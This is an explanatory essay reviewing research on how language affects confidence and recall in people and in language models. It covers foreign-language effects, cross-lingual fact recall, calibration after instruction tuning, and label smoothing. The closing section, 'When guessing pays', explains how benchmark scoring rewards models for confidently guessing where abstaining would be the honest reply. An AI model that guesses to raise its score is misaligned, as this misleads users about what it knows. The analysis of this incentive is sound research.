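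People judged the logic less accurately in their foreign language. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (Białek, 2023) explains that the researchers also compared people's confidence in wrong answers to problems with a conflict and in right answers to problems without one. People were less confident in the wrong answers, so they had some sense that something was wrong. This difference in confidence was smaller in the foreign language.

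This looks like a loss of discrimination, which Hu and colleagues could not have detected. But the measure is indirect, because the difference would also shrink if the foreign language lowered confidence mainly on the easy problems, where confidence starts out high. The reading studies found no clear loss of discrimination in a second language, but reading questions seldom depend so heavily on noticing that a tempting answer is wrong.

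Białek suggests that a foreign language weakens people's intuitions, including the sense that an answer may be wrong, and that they then spread their effort more randomly. This would help on problems where the first intuition is always wrong and hurt where intuition is reliable. He says nobody has tested the idea directly.

### Moses, Noah and false memories

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts that people in the original experiments gave such answers to 52% of the distorted questions, even though the researchers had told them that some questions might be unanswerable. The questions about Google and ChatGPT in Xiao and colleagues' study of models have the same form.

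Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues (2021), in *Moses or Noah?*, found that people fell for the Moses illusion more often in a foreign language, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty made people more watchful. Eye-tracking showed that people read the false details in much the same way in their native and foreign languages. Dhaene and colleagues conclude that a foreign language uses up mental capacity, so people process the meaning only partly.

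Other kinds of difficulty have had the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues cite research in which people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the text was harder to process. Unlike a hard-to-read font, a foreign language can also make the meaning harder to grasp, so the reader may have a reason to be cautious but be less able to act on it.

Evidence on memory is also divided. Grant, Pan and colleagues (2023) found fewer false memories in a foreign language. They believe people monitor their memories more closely when using one, according to UChicago News' *Using a foreign language can reduce false memories, study shows*. In *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, Dolgoarshinnaia and Martín-Luengo (2021) introduced misleading details and then tested whether people could remember where they had learned a piece of information. When people named the wrong source, they were much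 more confident when using the foreign language than when using their own. The cue-utilisation account would predict less confidence in the foreign language, unless the misleading detail came to mind easily.

### Fluent wording in a model

The probability a model gives to its own words is the closest counterpart to ease in a model. It is high when the next word is easy to predict. It is also one of the standard measures of confidence, and in free text it mixes two things:

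P(answer) = P(content) × P(wording, given the content)

Content here means what the answer asserts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A model may be almost certain of the content and still divide its probability among many ways of wording it. It may also be unsure which city is the capital but nearly certain of the other words in the sentence.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and only one carries the fact. A common measure of confidence multiplies the ten tokens' probabilities and takes the tenth root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. The table shows the result for a language where the model's wording is predictable and for one where it is less predictable.

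| Wording | Probability of the fact | Probability of each other token | Measured confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Predictable | 40% | 99% | 90% |
| Less predictable | 95% | 80% | 81% |
| Less predictable | 40% | 80% | 75% |

A doubtful fact in predictable wording scores 90%, while a nearly certain fact in less predictable wording scores 81%. Within each language, more certain facts still score higher, but only because the example gives every answer in that language equally predictable wording. The wording of real answers varies in predictability, which can hide differences in certainty about the facts.

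The way models split words into tokens can instead raise measured confidence. The same content takes more tokens in lower-resource languages. Once a model has written the first piece of a place name, the remaining pieces may be easy to predict, even if it is the wrong place, and these extra tokens raise the average probability per token. A model can therefore look less sure in Tamil or Yoruba than in English because of unusual wording, or surer because words are split into more tokens, even when its knowledge is the same. A multiple-choice letter has no wording to vary, so the problem mainly affects free text.

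LLaMA3's overconfidence on Bengali mathematics problems is a likely example. Xue and colleagues provide some more general evidence. They wrote questions specific to the culture, geography or society of five language communities and put them to Llama-3.1 in different languages. The model's confidence was generally most informative when a question was in the language of the community it was about. This advantage was larger for token probabilities than for stated confidence or the model's judgement of whether its answer was true.

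Xue and colleagues think that token probabilities reflect the training text more directly, because the main phase of training adjusts a model to make that text more probable. But their experiment can't separate fluency from knowledge, because training on Thai text about Thailand exposes a model to both the facts and the usual ways of expressing them.

### Written reasoning when recall fails

People who doubt their first answer may think again. A possible counterpart in models is chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, propose that a model's answer depends more on this text when the model can't simply recall the fact, as often happens in lower-resource languages.

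They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,347 exam questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. About half of the questions tested knowledge, in subjects such as medicine and world religions. The rest tested mathematics and formal logic. After a model had reasoned and chosen an answer, the researchers altered its reasoning and measured the change in the probability of that answer:

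reliance = log z − log z′

Here z is the probability of the original answer after the original reasoning, and z′ is its probability after the altered reasoning. In one test, a second model replaced a word of the reasoning with its opposite. In others, the researchers cut the reasoning short, replaced it with dots or had the second model paraphrase most of it.

On knowledge questions, models relied more on the reasoning in languages with less text. A one-word change shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, though the shifts that did occur were no larger on average. On mathematics and logic, average reliance hardly varied with the language, presumably because a model has to work out the answer in any language.

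The same contrast appeared in individual questions. Among the knowledge questions that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, the one-word change altered only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For mathematics and logic questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

The evidence for the low end of the scale is limited, because the models produced usable reasoning and an answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. When the researchers excluded combinations of model, subject and language with fewer than 30 usable answers, the difference between knowledge and reasoning shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer statistically significant. The difference was more robust when they replaced the reasoning with dots.

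#### Doubt about a language and doubt about an answer

The results superficially resemble those of Hu and colleagues. On knowledge questions, answers depended more on the reasoning in languages where the models gave their answers a lower average probability, with a correlation of −0.97 across the eight languages. Within individual languages, the correlation averaged −0.01. Knowing that a model was less confident in one Yoruba answer than in another did not help to predict which answer depended more on its reasoning.

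In people, the link held at the level of individual decisions. Even in Study 2, where language had no effect on how often people changed their minds, the odds of a change were about a third lower for each extra point in the feeling-of-rightness rating. Some of that may reflect differences between people, since hesitant people may both give lower ratings and change their minds more, but language differences can't explain it.

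The comparison is also uneven because Resck and colleagues measured confidence only after the model had finished reasoning. By then most answers had a probability close to 100%, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. The probability of an answer before any reasoning would be closer to a feeling of rightness. A study could measure that probability and check whether, within each language, low values predicted greater dependence on the reasoning.

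Resck and colleagues told models to reason step by step on every question in every language, whereas people in the moral dilemma studies could decide how long to reconsider. The experiment measured how far a model's answer depended on that reasoning, so it did not show that models reason more when they are unsure. If a model can't recall a fact, its answer will depend more on the preceding text, whether or not anything inside the model represents uncertainty.

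#### Near certainty in Yoruba

Among the usable outputs, accuracy fell from 67% in English to 31% in Yoruba (guessing would give 25%). Confidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen answer, fell only from 99% to 93%. The Yoruba figures come mostly from Gemma and Qwen, because the other two models rarely produced usable answers in Yoruba.

The reasoning probably explains much of this confidence. Once a model has written that option B is correct, B is the obvious next letter, even if its argument for B was bad. The probability then indicates how well the letter fits the preceding text, not how likely the answer is to be right.

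The predictability of the reasoning text was an even weaker sign of lower accuracy. On knowledge questions, its average log-probability barely changed with the amount of text available in a language, and on mathematics and logic it changed only slightly. By this measure, the models wrote about as fluently in languages where they were much less accurate. Longer spellings may have hidden some difficulty by adding easily predicted tokens, and the figures exclude the many attempts that failed altogether.

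### Effort in people and computation in models

People can feel the effort of reading a second language, and that feeling can lower their confidence even when their answers are no worse. None of the studies of models shows a comparable effect. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the token is to predict. A question in Yoruba may need more tokens, and so more computation in total, but there is no evidence that the extra computation makes the model less confident.

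The mechanism therefore does not appear to carry over from people to models, although ease can mislead both. A model could still have its own cue to doubt, such as wording that is unusual compared with its training text. Researchers could test this in English by rewriting questions in rarer words without making them harder to answer. If confidence fell while accuracy stayed the same, unfamiliar wording would be affecting the model much as a second language sometimes affects people.

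## Facts that can be recalled in one language but not another

When a model replies "I don't know" to a question in Tamil, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it from English text and be unable to recall it when asked in Tamil. Asking in another language may retrieve a fact the model has learned, but one it never learned has to come from more training or a web search.

A single reply doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or just can't recall it in that language. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview said it was unsure about questions from single-language Wikipedia articles, it might have recalled some of the answers in the article's own language. A probe that detects likely mistakes can't distinguish the two cases either, because both produce mistakes. The simplest test is to ask the same question in several languages.

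### Noise and bias

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran this test with ECLeKTic, a set of about 5,500 questions in 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia page that exists in only one language, the source language. The other 11 are target languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% of the questions correctly in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages. The figures were 64.6% and 58.6% for GPT-5, and 44.3% and 30.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

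When asked in Hindi what year Kreeda Bharti began, a question drawn from a Hindi page, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992, but it was often wrong when asked in Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues consider two explanations. The first, bias, is that the model fails to retrieve the fact when asked in Hebrew, in which case its guesses should centre on the wrong year and could fall almost anywhere in history. The second, noise, is that the model retrieves the fact but is less sure of it, in which case its answers should still centre on 1992 but spread more widely around it.

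In their mathematical version, the model gives every possible answer a score. The list of scores, z, fixes the order of the answers, and a scale α sets how strongly the model favours the top one:

source language: probabilities = softmax(α_s z)

target language, noise: probabilities = softmax(α_t z)

target language, bias: probabilities = softmax(α_t z′)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With noise, the same answer still ranks highest, but α_t is smaller than α_s, so the model gives that answer less often. With bias, a different answer ranks highest in z′.

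Sampling a model repeatedly and taking its most common answer can correct random errors, but not a tendency to favor the wrong answer. Suppose a model nearly always names Canberra as Australia's capital in English, but in Tamil it sometimes says Canberra and sometimes Sydney. The table shows how often Canberra is the most common answer in a batch of Tamil samples.

| Samples | Noise (each sample is right 60% of the time) | Bias (each sample is right 40% of the time) |
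|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With many samples, about 60% agree with the most common answer in both columns. Measuring confidence by agreement among the Tamil samples would therefore give the same figure whether that answer was Canberra or Sydney. Comparing it with the English answer would distinguish the two cases.

#### The majority-vote test

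Piratla and colleagues proved that, as answers become less random, answers in the source and target languages should agree more often if the errors are noise, and almost never if they are bias. They took ten answers per question in each language and found that the distance between the source and target answers shrank steadily as they combined more of them. They estimate that the noise explanation fits about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of a set of exam questions with answer options in mixed languages. On questions that ask for a year, combining ten answers left no statistically significant gap in accuracy for three of the four models tested.

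They did not turn off the randomness in sampling, because doing so introduced errors of its own. Gemini dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986 every time with the randomness off, but its answers averaged 1991.7 with it on.

The 90% figure is a share of all questions, including those a model answers equally well in every language, so bias could cause much more than 10% of the errors. According to the published figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in the source language and wrong in the target language on about 20% of pairs. If the remaining 10% of questions were all among those pairs, bias would account for half of them. The researchers also averaged the target answers over all 11 languages before comparing them with the source, which would dilute a consistent error in one language.

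#### From confidence in one language to confidence in another

If the errors are noise, a model that is very sure of a fact in the source language should also be fairly sure of it in the target language. Piratla and colleagues derive a minimum for the target confidence, where confidence is the probability of the most likely answer:

target confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c) / c)^γ)

Here c is the confidence in the source language, m is the number of possible answers, and γ = α_t/α_s. With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, a source confidence of 50% guarantees only 25% in the target language. A source confidence of 90% guarantees 50%, and 99% guarantees 77%.

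The results fit this pattern. The more often a model repeated the same answer in the source language, the more often its most common answer in the target language matched, and at the highest confidence the gap nearly disappeared. But the formula doesn't determine how large γ is. If γ is close to zero in a language with little training text, the guarantee falls to one in m, the same as guessing. Piratla and colleagues limit their claim to languages that are well represented in training. The low-resource languages in their closest comparison were Hebrew and Indonesian, which have far more text than Khmer or Lao.

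Noise harms a model's self-knowledge less than bias does. If a model's answers vary, sampling it several times reveals its uncertainty, but a biased model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Names as a weak point

Much of the difficulty seems to come from recognising names. When Piratla and colleagues translated a question but left its names in the source language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. But models can recognise a name even if it isn't common in a language. They answered a question about the Hindu pilgrimage site of Pavagadh correctly in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

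Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested the effect of names alone in older and smaller models. They kept a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" in English and replaced only "Paris" with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. The models' predictions changed more when the name came from a language unlike English or used another script. Copying some internal activations from the all-English sentence made the predictions more consistent again in some models but not in others. Where this worked, the model evidently had an answer that it had failed to recall from the foreign name, although copying those activations is close to giving the model the English name.

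### Answering by way of another language

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such facts by having models switch languages while answering. In the simplest version, the model translates the question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. In another, it first picks the language most likely to have information on the subject and then answers in that language. The instructions are always in the language of the question.

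They used ECLeKTic and a second set, CLIKE, whose facts appear in Wikipedia in all the languages tested. The last two rows of the table combine 13 attempts, using the best published method for choosing a final answer.

| Method | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| Going through English | 47.6% | 66.2% |
| Going through a language the model chooses | 53.1% | 70.4% |
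| 13 attempts in the question's language | 50.6% | 64.0% |
| 13 attempts in languages the model chooses | 59.3% | 75.0% |

Letting the model choose its language added more than 8 points over reasoning once in the question's language. Making 13 attempts in the question's language added 6 points on ECLeKTic and 2 on CLIKE. Noise within the question's language doesn't seem to be the whole problem, but these results don't refute Piratla and colleagues, because 13 samples remove only part of the noise and answers in the chosen language may be less noisy. The CLIKE results also show that a model can fail to recall a fact in a language in which that fact is available.

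Two examples show how a model can miss a fact when it goes through English. Asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his degree, the model answered through English with the University of Buenos Aires, a natural guess for an Argentine. Through Spanish, it correctly named the National University of La Plata. Asked in Japanese which company built the Preconsa district, it wrote the name as "Prikon" in English and said it could find no information. Through Spanish, it spelled the name correctly and identified the company as PRECONSA. The model said it could find no information because it had failed to recognise the name, though its correct answer through Spanish may have been a guess based on the district's name.

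At least one of the model's 13 attempts in chosen languages was right for 81.7% of ECLeKTic questions, but the best method picked the right answer for only 59.3%. Diskind and colleagues caution that some of the correct attempts may be luck. Still, for more than a fifth of the questions, the model produced a right answer that the method failed to pick out from the wrong ones, which is a failure of discrimination.

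### Which facts depend on the language

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open-weight models 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French and 45% to 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. On average, a model got 52% of the questions right in some languages and wrong in others. This figure overstates how much knowledge depends on language, because the questions had four options and a model that guessed independently in each language would get 82% of them right in some languages and wrong in others.

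Some differences are harder to explain by guessing. For 181 questions, at least ten models were right in English but wrong in three or more of the other languages. Many of these questions were about sport, films, people, food and animals. On a larger set of French questions, models did best on subjects such as history and geography, and worst on music, films, people and news. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that standard reference works repeat popular culture less often. Access to a search engine raised one model's accuracy on the French set from 47% to 79%, which shows that the model either lacked the facts or couldn't recall them, but doesn't show which of the two was the cause.

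#### Local facts in the local language

English is not always the best language for recall. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages with two kinds of exam question: general ones, and ones about the culture of a place where people speak the language. They asked both kinds in English and in the local language. A model might do badly in Telugu because it reads Telugu poorly, even if it recalls facts about local culture better in Telugu. To separate the two effects, they subtracted one gap from the other:

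knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, general questions)

They measured each gap on an ability scale that accounts for question difficulty. The table converts the average gaps into accuracy in the local language on a question that a model would get right 70% of the time in English.

| Languages | General question | Cultural question |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 41% | 64% |
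| Bengali, Greek | 47% | 64% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 52% | 69% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 58% | 74% |

Models' performance dropped much less on cultural questions than on general ones, and in the best-resourced languages they answered cultural questions better than in English. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the main combinations of model and language. Even without the correction, the four closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language.

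Translation may explain part of this advantage. The general questions came from a translated benchmark, while the cultural ones were originally in the local language and a model translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers scores on general questions in the local language and on cultural questions in English, and both effects widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers checked the English translations and kept only good ones, which should reduce the problem.

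Asking in English doesn't help with many local facts. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions originally written in several languages, found only modest gains from translating the questions into English. A check found direct English-language evidence for the answers to just 43 of 913 non-English questions. A small model trained with a focus on French scored 13.1% on the French questions, while a general multilingual model of similar size scored 3.6%. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the general model had never learned many of these facts in any language.

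### Learning in one language and recalling in another

People can also find it harder to recall something in a language other than the one they learned it in. Psychologists explain this by encoding specificity, the idea that memory stores some of the context of learning, such as the language used, and that the same context later makes recall easier.

Wußing, Grabner and colleagues (2023), in *Language-switching and retrieval-based learning*, had 117 adults, mostly university students, read two German texts explaining 20 mathematical concepts, such as a tautology or a bijective function. One group then practised and took the final test in German, another practised in German but took the test in English, and a third switched to English before practising. In the test, a week later, participants read short explanations and supplied the terms. The group that stayed in German recalled an average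 of 7.0 of the 20 terms, compared with 4.9 for those who switched. The researchers had chosen terms that look much alike in both languages, such as "surjektiv" and "surjective", so few participants can have failed only because they didn't know the English word.

The loss was statistically significant only for people who switched before the practice. They had also learned less from it, getting 23% of the practice questions right compared with 45% in the other groups, so much of what they failed to recall may never have been firmly in memory. On a second test, in which participants judged whether statements applying the concepts were true, switching made no significant difference. All the switches were into English, the weaker language, and nobody learned in English, so the effect of switching can't be separated from the effect of working in English.

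Other experiments tested switches in both directions. Spelke and Tsivkin trained Russian–English bilinguals to solve arithmetic problems in one of their languages. According to *Number transcoding in bilinguals*, they did worse in the untrained language, whether it was their first or their second. Researchers later found a similar drop in performance among pupils in years 9 and 11 who had trained in German or French. *Early Literacy and Numeracy Skills in Bilingual Minority Children* describes work in which bilinguals retrieved exact numbers better in the language of training, but approximate numbers equally well in both. Wußing and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of such drops for facts about chemistry, biology and history, the kind of material that Marian and Fausey studied in 2006.

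People don't always do worse when the language changes. *Reevaluating the Language of Learning Advantage in Bilingual Arithmetic* discusses a study by McClain and Huang in which Spanish–English bilinguals did arithmetic equally fast in their preferred and non-preferred languages when each language had its own session. Their speeds differed only when they used both languages in one session, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from switching languages. In *Mixing Languages during Learning?*, people equally fluent in two languages learned the meanings of invented objects as well from mixed-language lessons as from lessons in one language.

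Wußing and colleagues did not ask participants how confident they were, so their results don't show whether people notice when switching languages keeps them from recalling something they learned. They also did not retest anyone in German. A study could do both by asking people, after each failure in English, whether they thought they would know the term in German, and then testing them in German. Researchers could test a model the same way.

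### What agreement between languages shows

Comparing a model's answers to the same question in several languages gives evidence that a single statement of confidence can't. If the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, even if the model expresses high confidence in each. If the model answers "I don't know" in Hebrew but consistently gives a specific, correct answer in Hindi, the fact is stored in the model but can't be recalled in Hebrew. Some methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer already use feedback in several languages.

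Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake in every language. If it is right in both of two languages on a share *a* of the questions, and gives the same wrong answer in both on a share *s*, then

share of matching answers that are right = a / (a + s)

With *a* at 45% and *s* at 5%, 90% of matching answers are right. If *s* is 20%, only 69% are.

Models can often give the same wrong answer in two languages. *FirmCORe* (2026) tested models in two languages on reasoning about how companies might work together, a harder task than recalling a fact. The models gave the same wrong answer in both languages on between 21.5% (Qwen3.6-27B) and 38.8% (Gemma3-12B) of questions. Gemma gave two different wrong answers on a further 43.3%, so it was right in both languages on at most 17.9%. At least two thirds of its matching answers were therefore wrong.

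Methods that make a model's answers more consistent across languages can also make its errors more alike. Diskind and colleagues found that changing language while answering raised agreement between languages from 49.8% to as much as 74.1%, about 6 points more than the gain in accuracy would explain. Because right answers nearly always agree with each other and rarely agree with wrong ones, most of those 6 points must have come from pairs of wrong answers.

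The answers also need to come from separate conversations. When Diskind and colleagues had a model work through several languages in one reply, it kept its first answer in 99% of cases, so agreement between languages within a reply adds little evidence beyond the first answer.

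## How training raises confidence without raising accuracy

A model that can't recall a fact in Yoruba should spread its probability over several possible answers. Training can make it concentrate that probability on one answer without teaching it anything about the question. This can happen during instruction tuning, when developers train a model further, after its main training, on examples of instructions and good replies.

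### Instruction tuning and a test in 42 languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, compared published models before and after instruction tuning and found that calibration was worse afterwards across all the languages they tested. They then tuned Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B themselves, using three public sets of instructions (Alpaca, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture) in languages with plenty of text.

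They tested the models on two sets of exam questions. GlobalMMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. MMLU-ProX has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options in each of 29 languages. The table shows some GlobalMMLU results for Gemma2-2B. "Tuned" means tuned on OpenHermes, and "smoothed" means tuned on the same data with label smoothing, a change to the training target.

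| Language | Accuracy, untuned | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, untuned | ECE, tuned | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1% | 52.9% | 3.2% | 31.1% | 4.5% |
| Ukrainian | 33.1% | 38.8% | 5.1% | 39.5% | 4.2% |
| Bengali | 30.1% | 33.2% | 6.9% | 37.3% | 4.6% |
| Yoruba | 27.6% | 29.6% | 6.8% | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Amharic | 26.8% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 18.7% | 8.3% |
| Mean of all 42 | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |

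The tuning data contained no Yoruba. Before tuning, the model was close to guessing in Yoruba, and its probabilities were suitably even, with an entropy (a measure of evenness) of 1.80 bits out of a possible 2. Tuning raised accuracy by 2 points and cut entropy to 1.30 bits. After tuning, the model was right less than 30% of the time, but its average confidence was about 54% if all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

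Tuning worsened calibration even in languages included in the tuning data. ECE rose by 28 points in English and by 17 in Yoruba, and of the languages in the table it ended up highest in Ukrainian and Bengali. The tuned model was still less confident in Yoruba than in English, but Yoruba stands out because the added confidence came with almost no gain in accuracy.

### Stretching the scores

Training can raise a model's confidence without changing its answers, and therefore its accuracy, if it scales up the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Suppose the top option scores 0.3 and the other three score 0. The top option then has a probability of 31%. If training multiplies every score by five, the same option still ranks first, but its probability rises to 60%.

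A model uses most of the same weights for every language, including those that turn its last hidden state into scores. If tuning on English replies widens the gaps between scores, it will probably widen them in Yoruba too. Huang and colleagues suggest another cause, drawn from work on models that combine images and text. Fine-tuning can make a model's representations of different inputs more alike, and theoretical work links this to worse calibration on unfamiliar data. Huang and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

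### Label smoothing

Ordinary training teaches a model to give the correct next token a probability of 100%. It can never quite reach this target, so it always gains by pushing the scores further apart. Label smoothing replaces the target with a slightly less certain one:

tₖ = (1 − β) yₖ + β/K

loss = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible outputs, yₖ is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others, pₖ is the model's probability for output k, and β sets the amount of smoothing. With four outputs and β = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the correct output and 2.5% for each of the others. Raising the correct output's probability from 92.5% to 99.7%, with the rest split evenly, reduces the ordinary loss from 0.08 to almost zero but increases the smoothed loss from 0.35 to 0.52. The smoothed loss therefore discourages the model from pushing the scores further apart. In instruction tuning, K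 is the size of the vocabulary, because the model predicts tokens.

Huang and colleagues prove that the extra term in the loss acts roughly as a penalty on the average gap between the highest score and the others. The penalty is not specific to any language. If the model is overconfident in Yoruba because English training widened these gaps, limiting them in English should limit them in Yoruba as well. The Gemma2-2B results are consistent with this. Smoothing brought the Yoruba ECE back to 6.5% without any Yoruba training data, and average accuracy over the 42 languages was only 0.2 points lower than with ordinary tuning.

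However, smoothing may not have improved the model's sense of what it knows. A low ECE in Yoruba may only mean that the probabilities are flat, as with LLaMA3, and the study reports no AUROC.

The results were most dramatic for Gemma2-2B, the smallest model. After tuning on OpenHermes, average ECE on GlobalMMLU rose only from 4.1% to 5.3% in Mistral and from 2.3% to 7.1% in Llama, and in Yoruba it barely moved in either. Tuning on Alpaca raised the average much more, to 19.2% in Mistral and 16.2% in Llama, and smoothing then removed only about 3 points. In one case, Mistral in Amharic, smoothing increased ECE from 14.4% after ordinary tuning on Alpaca to 20.4% with β at 0.1 and 32.1% with β at 0.2.

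### The base model and the training that follows

The models that Du and colleagues tested allow a different comparison, because many developers had further trained the same few base models in their own ways. The researchers split the variation among their 325 combinations of model and language into parts.

| Source of variation | Loss of accuracy | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 60% | 42% |
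| Base model | 34% | 20% |
| Differences between models with the same base | 3% | 22% |
| Unexplained | 3% | 16% |

For a given language and base model, a developer's own training has little effect on how much accuracy a model loses outside English, but it has more effect on whether the model's confidence falls too. For example, Jeffan-31B-1710 and karpo-decision-31B both come from Gemma 4, but outside English, overconfidence grew by 0.1 points in the first and 2.4 points in the second.

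Most of the base model's effect on accuracy came from particular languages, above all Tamil. One developer's model built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points in Tamil, while the same developer's model built on Gemma 4 lost 3.0. Across all the models, those built on Qwen3.8 lost 33 points on knowledge questions in Tamil, compared with 13 for those built on Gemma 4. The analysis covers only three base models, and only two of the 25 systems used Qwen3.5 alone, so the exact percentages might change with a wider selection.

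#### What 81 training runs could repair

Du and colleagues tested the three base models before any training for this kind of task, then did 81 training runs of their own, to separate the effect of the base model from that of the developer's methods. Most runs used 24,000 questions with marked answers and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The table compares the base models with some of these runs and with the average published model. Both measures are changes relative to English, in percentage points, and the overconfidence figures are averages over 13 languages.

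| Base model | Training | Change in accuracy, Tamil | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | −3.9 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | English questions | −4.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 4 | English and 13 other languages | −4.0 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Published models | −4.0 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | None | −21.4 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.8 | English questions | −19.6 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | English and 13 other languages | −14.4 | +1.0 |
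| Qwen3.8 | Published models | −15.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | None | −16.3 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | English questions | −15.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | English and 13 other languages | −12.5 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Published models | −4.6 | +1.6 |

The large losses in Tamil were already there in the untuned Qwen models, so they came from earlier training. Before tuning, Gemma 4 was about equally confident in every language, even though it was less accurate outside English. After training on marked answers, it was less confident in the languages where it was less accurate, but the drop in accuracy outside English barely changed.

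Replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 English questions in Qwen3.8's training with Tamil ones cut the loss from 19.6 points to 13.9, but replacing 8,000 cut it only to 11.9. The subject of the Tamil questions made little difference. Adjusting all the model's weights worked no better than adjusting the small added set, and it did worse at higher learning rates.

Skills could also transfer from English. Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil mathematics problems rose from 56% to 84% after training on mathematics in English alone. But training it in English to judge whether a passage was relevant to a query lowered its accuracy on that task in Tamil from 94% to 67%. Its English accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop in Tamil.

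The published models built on Qwen3.5 lost only 4.6 points in Tamil, far less than in any of the researchers' own runs. Even when the researchers used 12 times as much training data, Qwen3.5 lost 9.6 points. The published models' developers evidently found a way to limit the loss, but they have not disclosed their exact training data.

#### Two kinds of tuning with opposite effects

Tuning made calibration worse in the experiments of Huang and colleagues and better in those of Du and colleagues, most likely because the training material differed. Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate good replies, whether or not it knows the facts in them. Du and colleagues trained their models on questions like those in the test. The loss was large whenever a model was confident in a wrong option, so the training directly discouraged confident mistakes. The models also differed in size and age, so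 the comparison doesn't prove that the training material caused the difference.

Du and colleagues found that overconfidence outside English grew by 1.8 points with label smoothing and 1.1 points without it. They treat differences under 1 point as noise, so this is weak evidence against smoothing. Their measure also compares each language with English, so it would not show a drop in confidence that was the same in every language, including English.

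### When guessing pays

Developers then train models by rewarding good answers, and they choose between versions partly by test scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so a model can only gain by answering. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

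They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine.

Kalai and colleagues make this argument about questions in general, not about languages, but it might matter more in a language where a model knows less. Suppose, for example, that a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions in English and 40 in another language, and that a quarter of its guesses on the rest are right.

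| Language and policy | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score with one point off for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, guesses | 85 | 15 | 85 | 70 |
| English, abstains | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Other language, guesses | 55 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Other language, abstains | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing adds 5 points in English and 15 in the other language, so for a developer optimising for scores in both, guessing raises scores most where the model is weakest. A developer who tested only in English could cause the same problem, because always answering produces only 15 wrong answers in English but 45 in the other language if the habit carries over. Nobody seems to have tested for this carry-over by training a model with and without a penalty in one language and measuring how readily it guesses in another.

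#### Rare facts

Models also guess more often where training data is sparse. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate just after its main training should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities fit the training text well. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then predict that text poorly.

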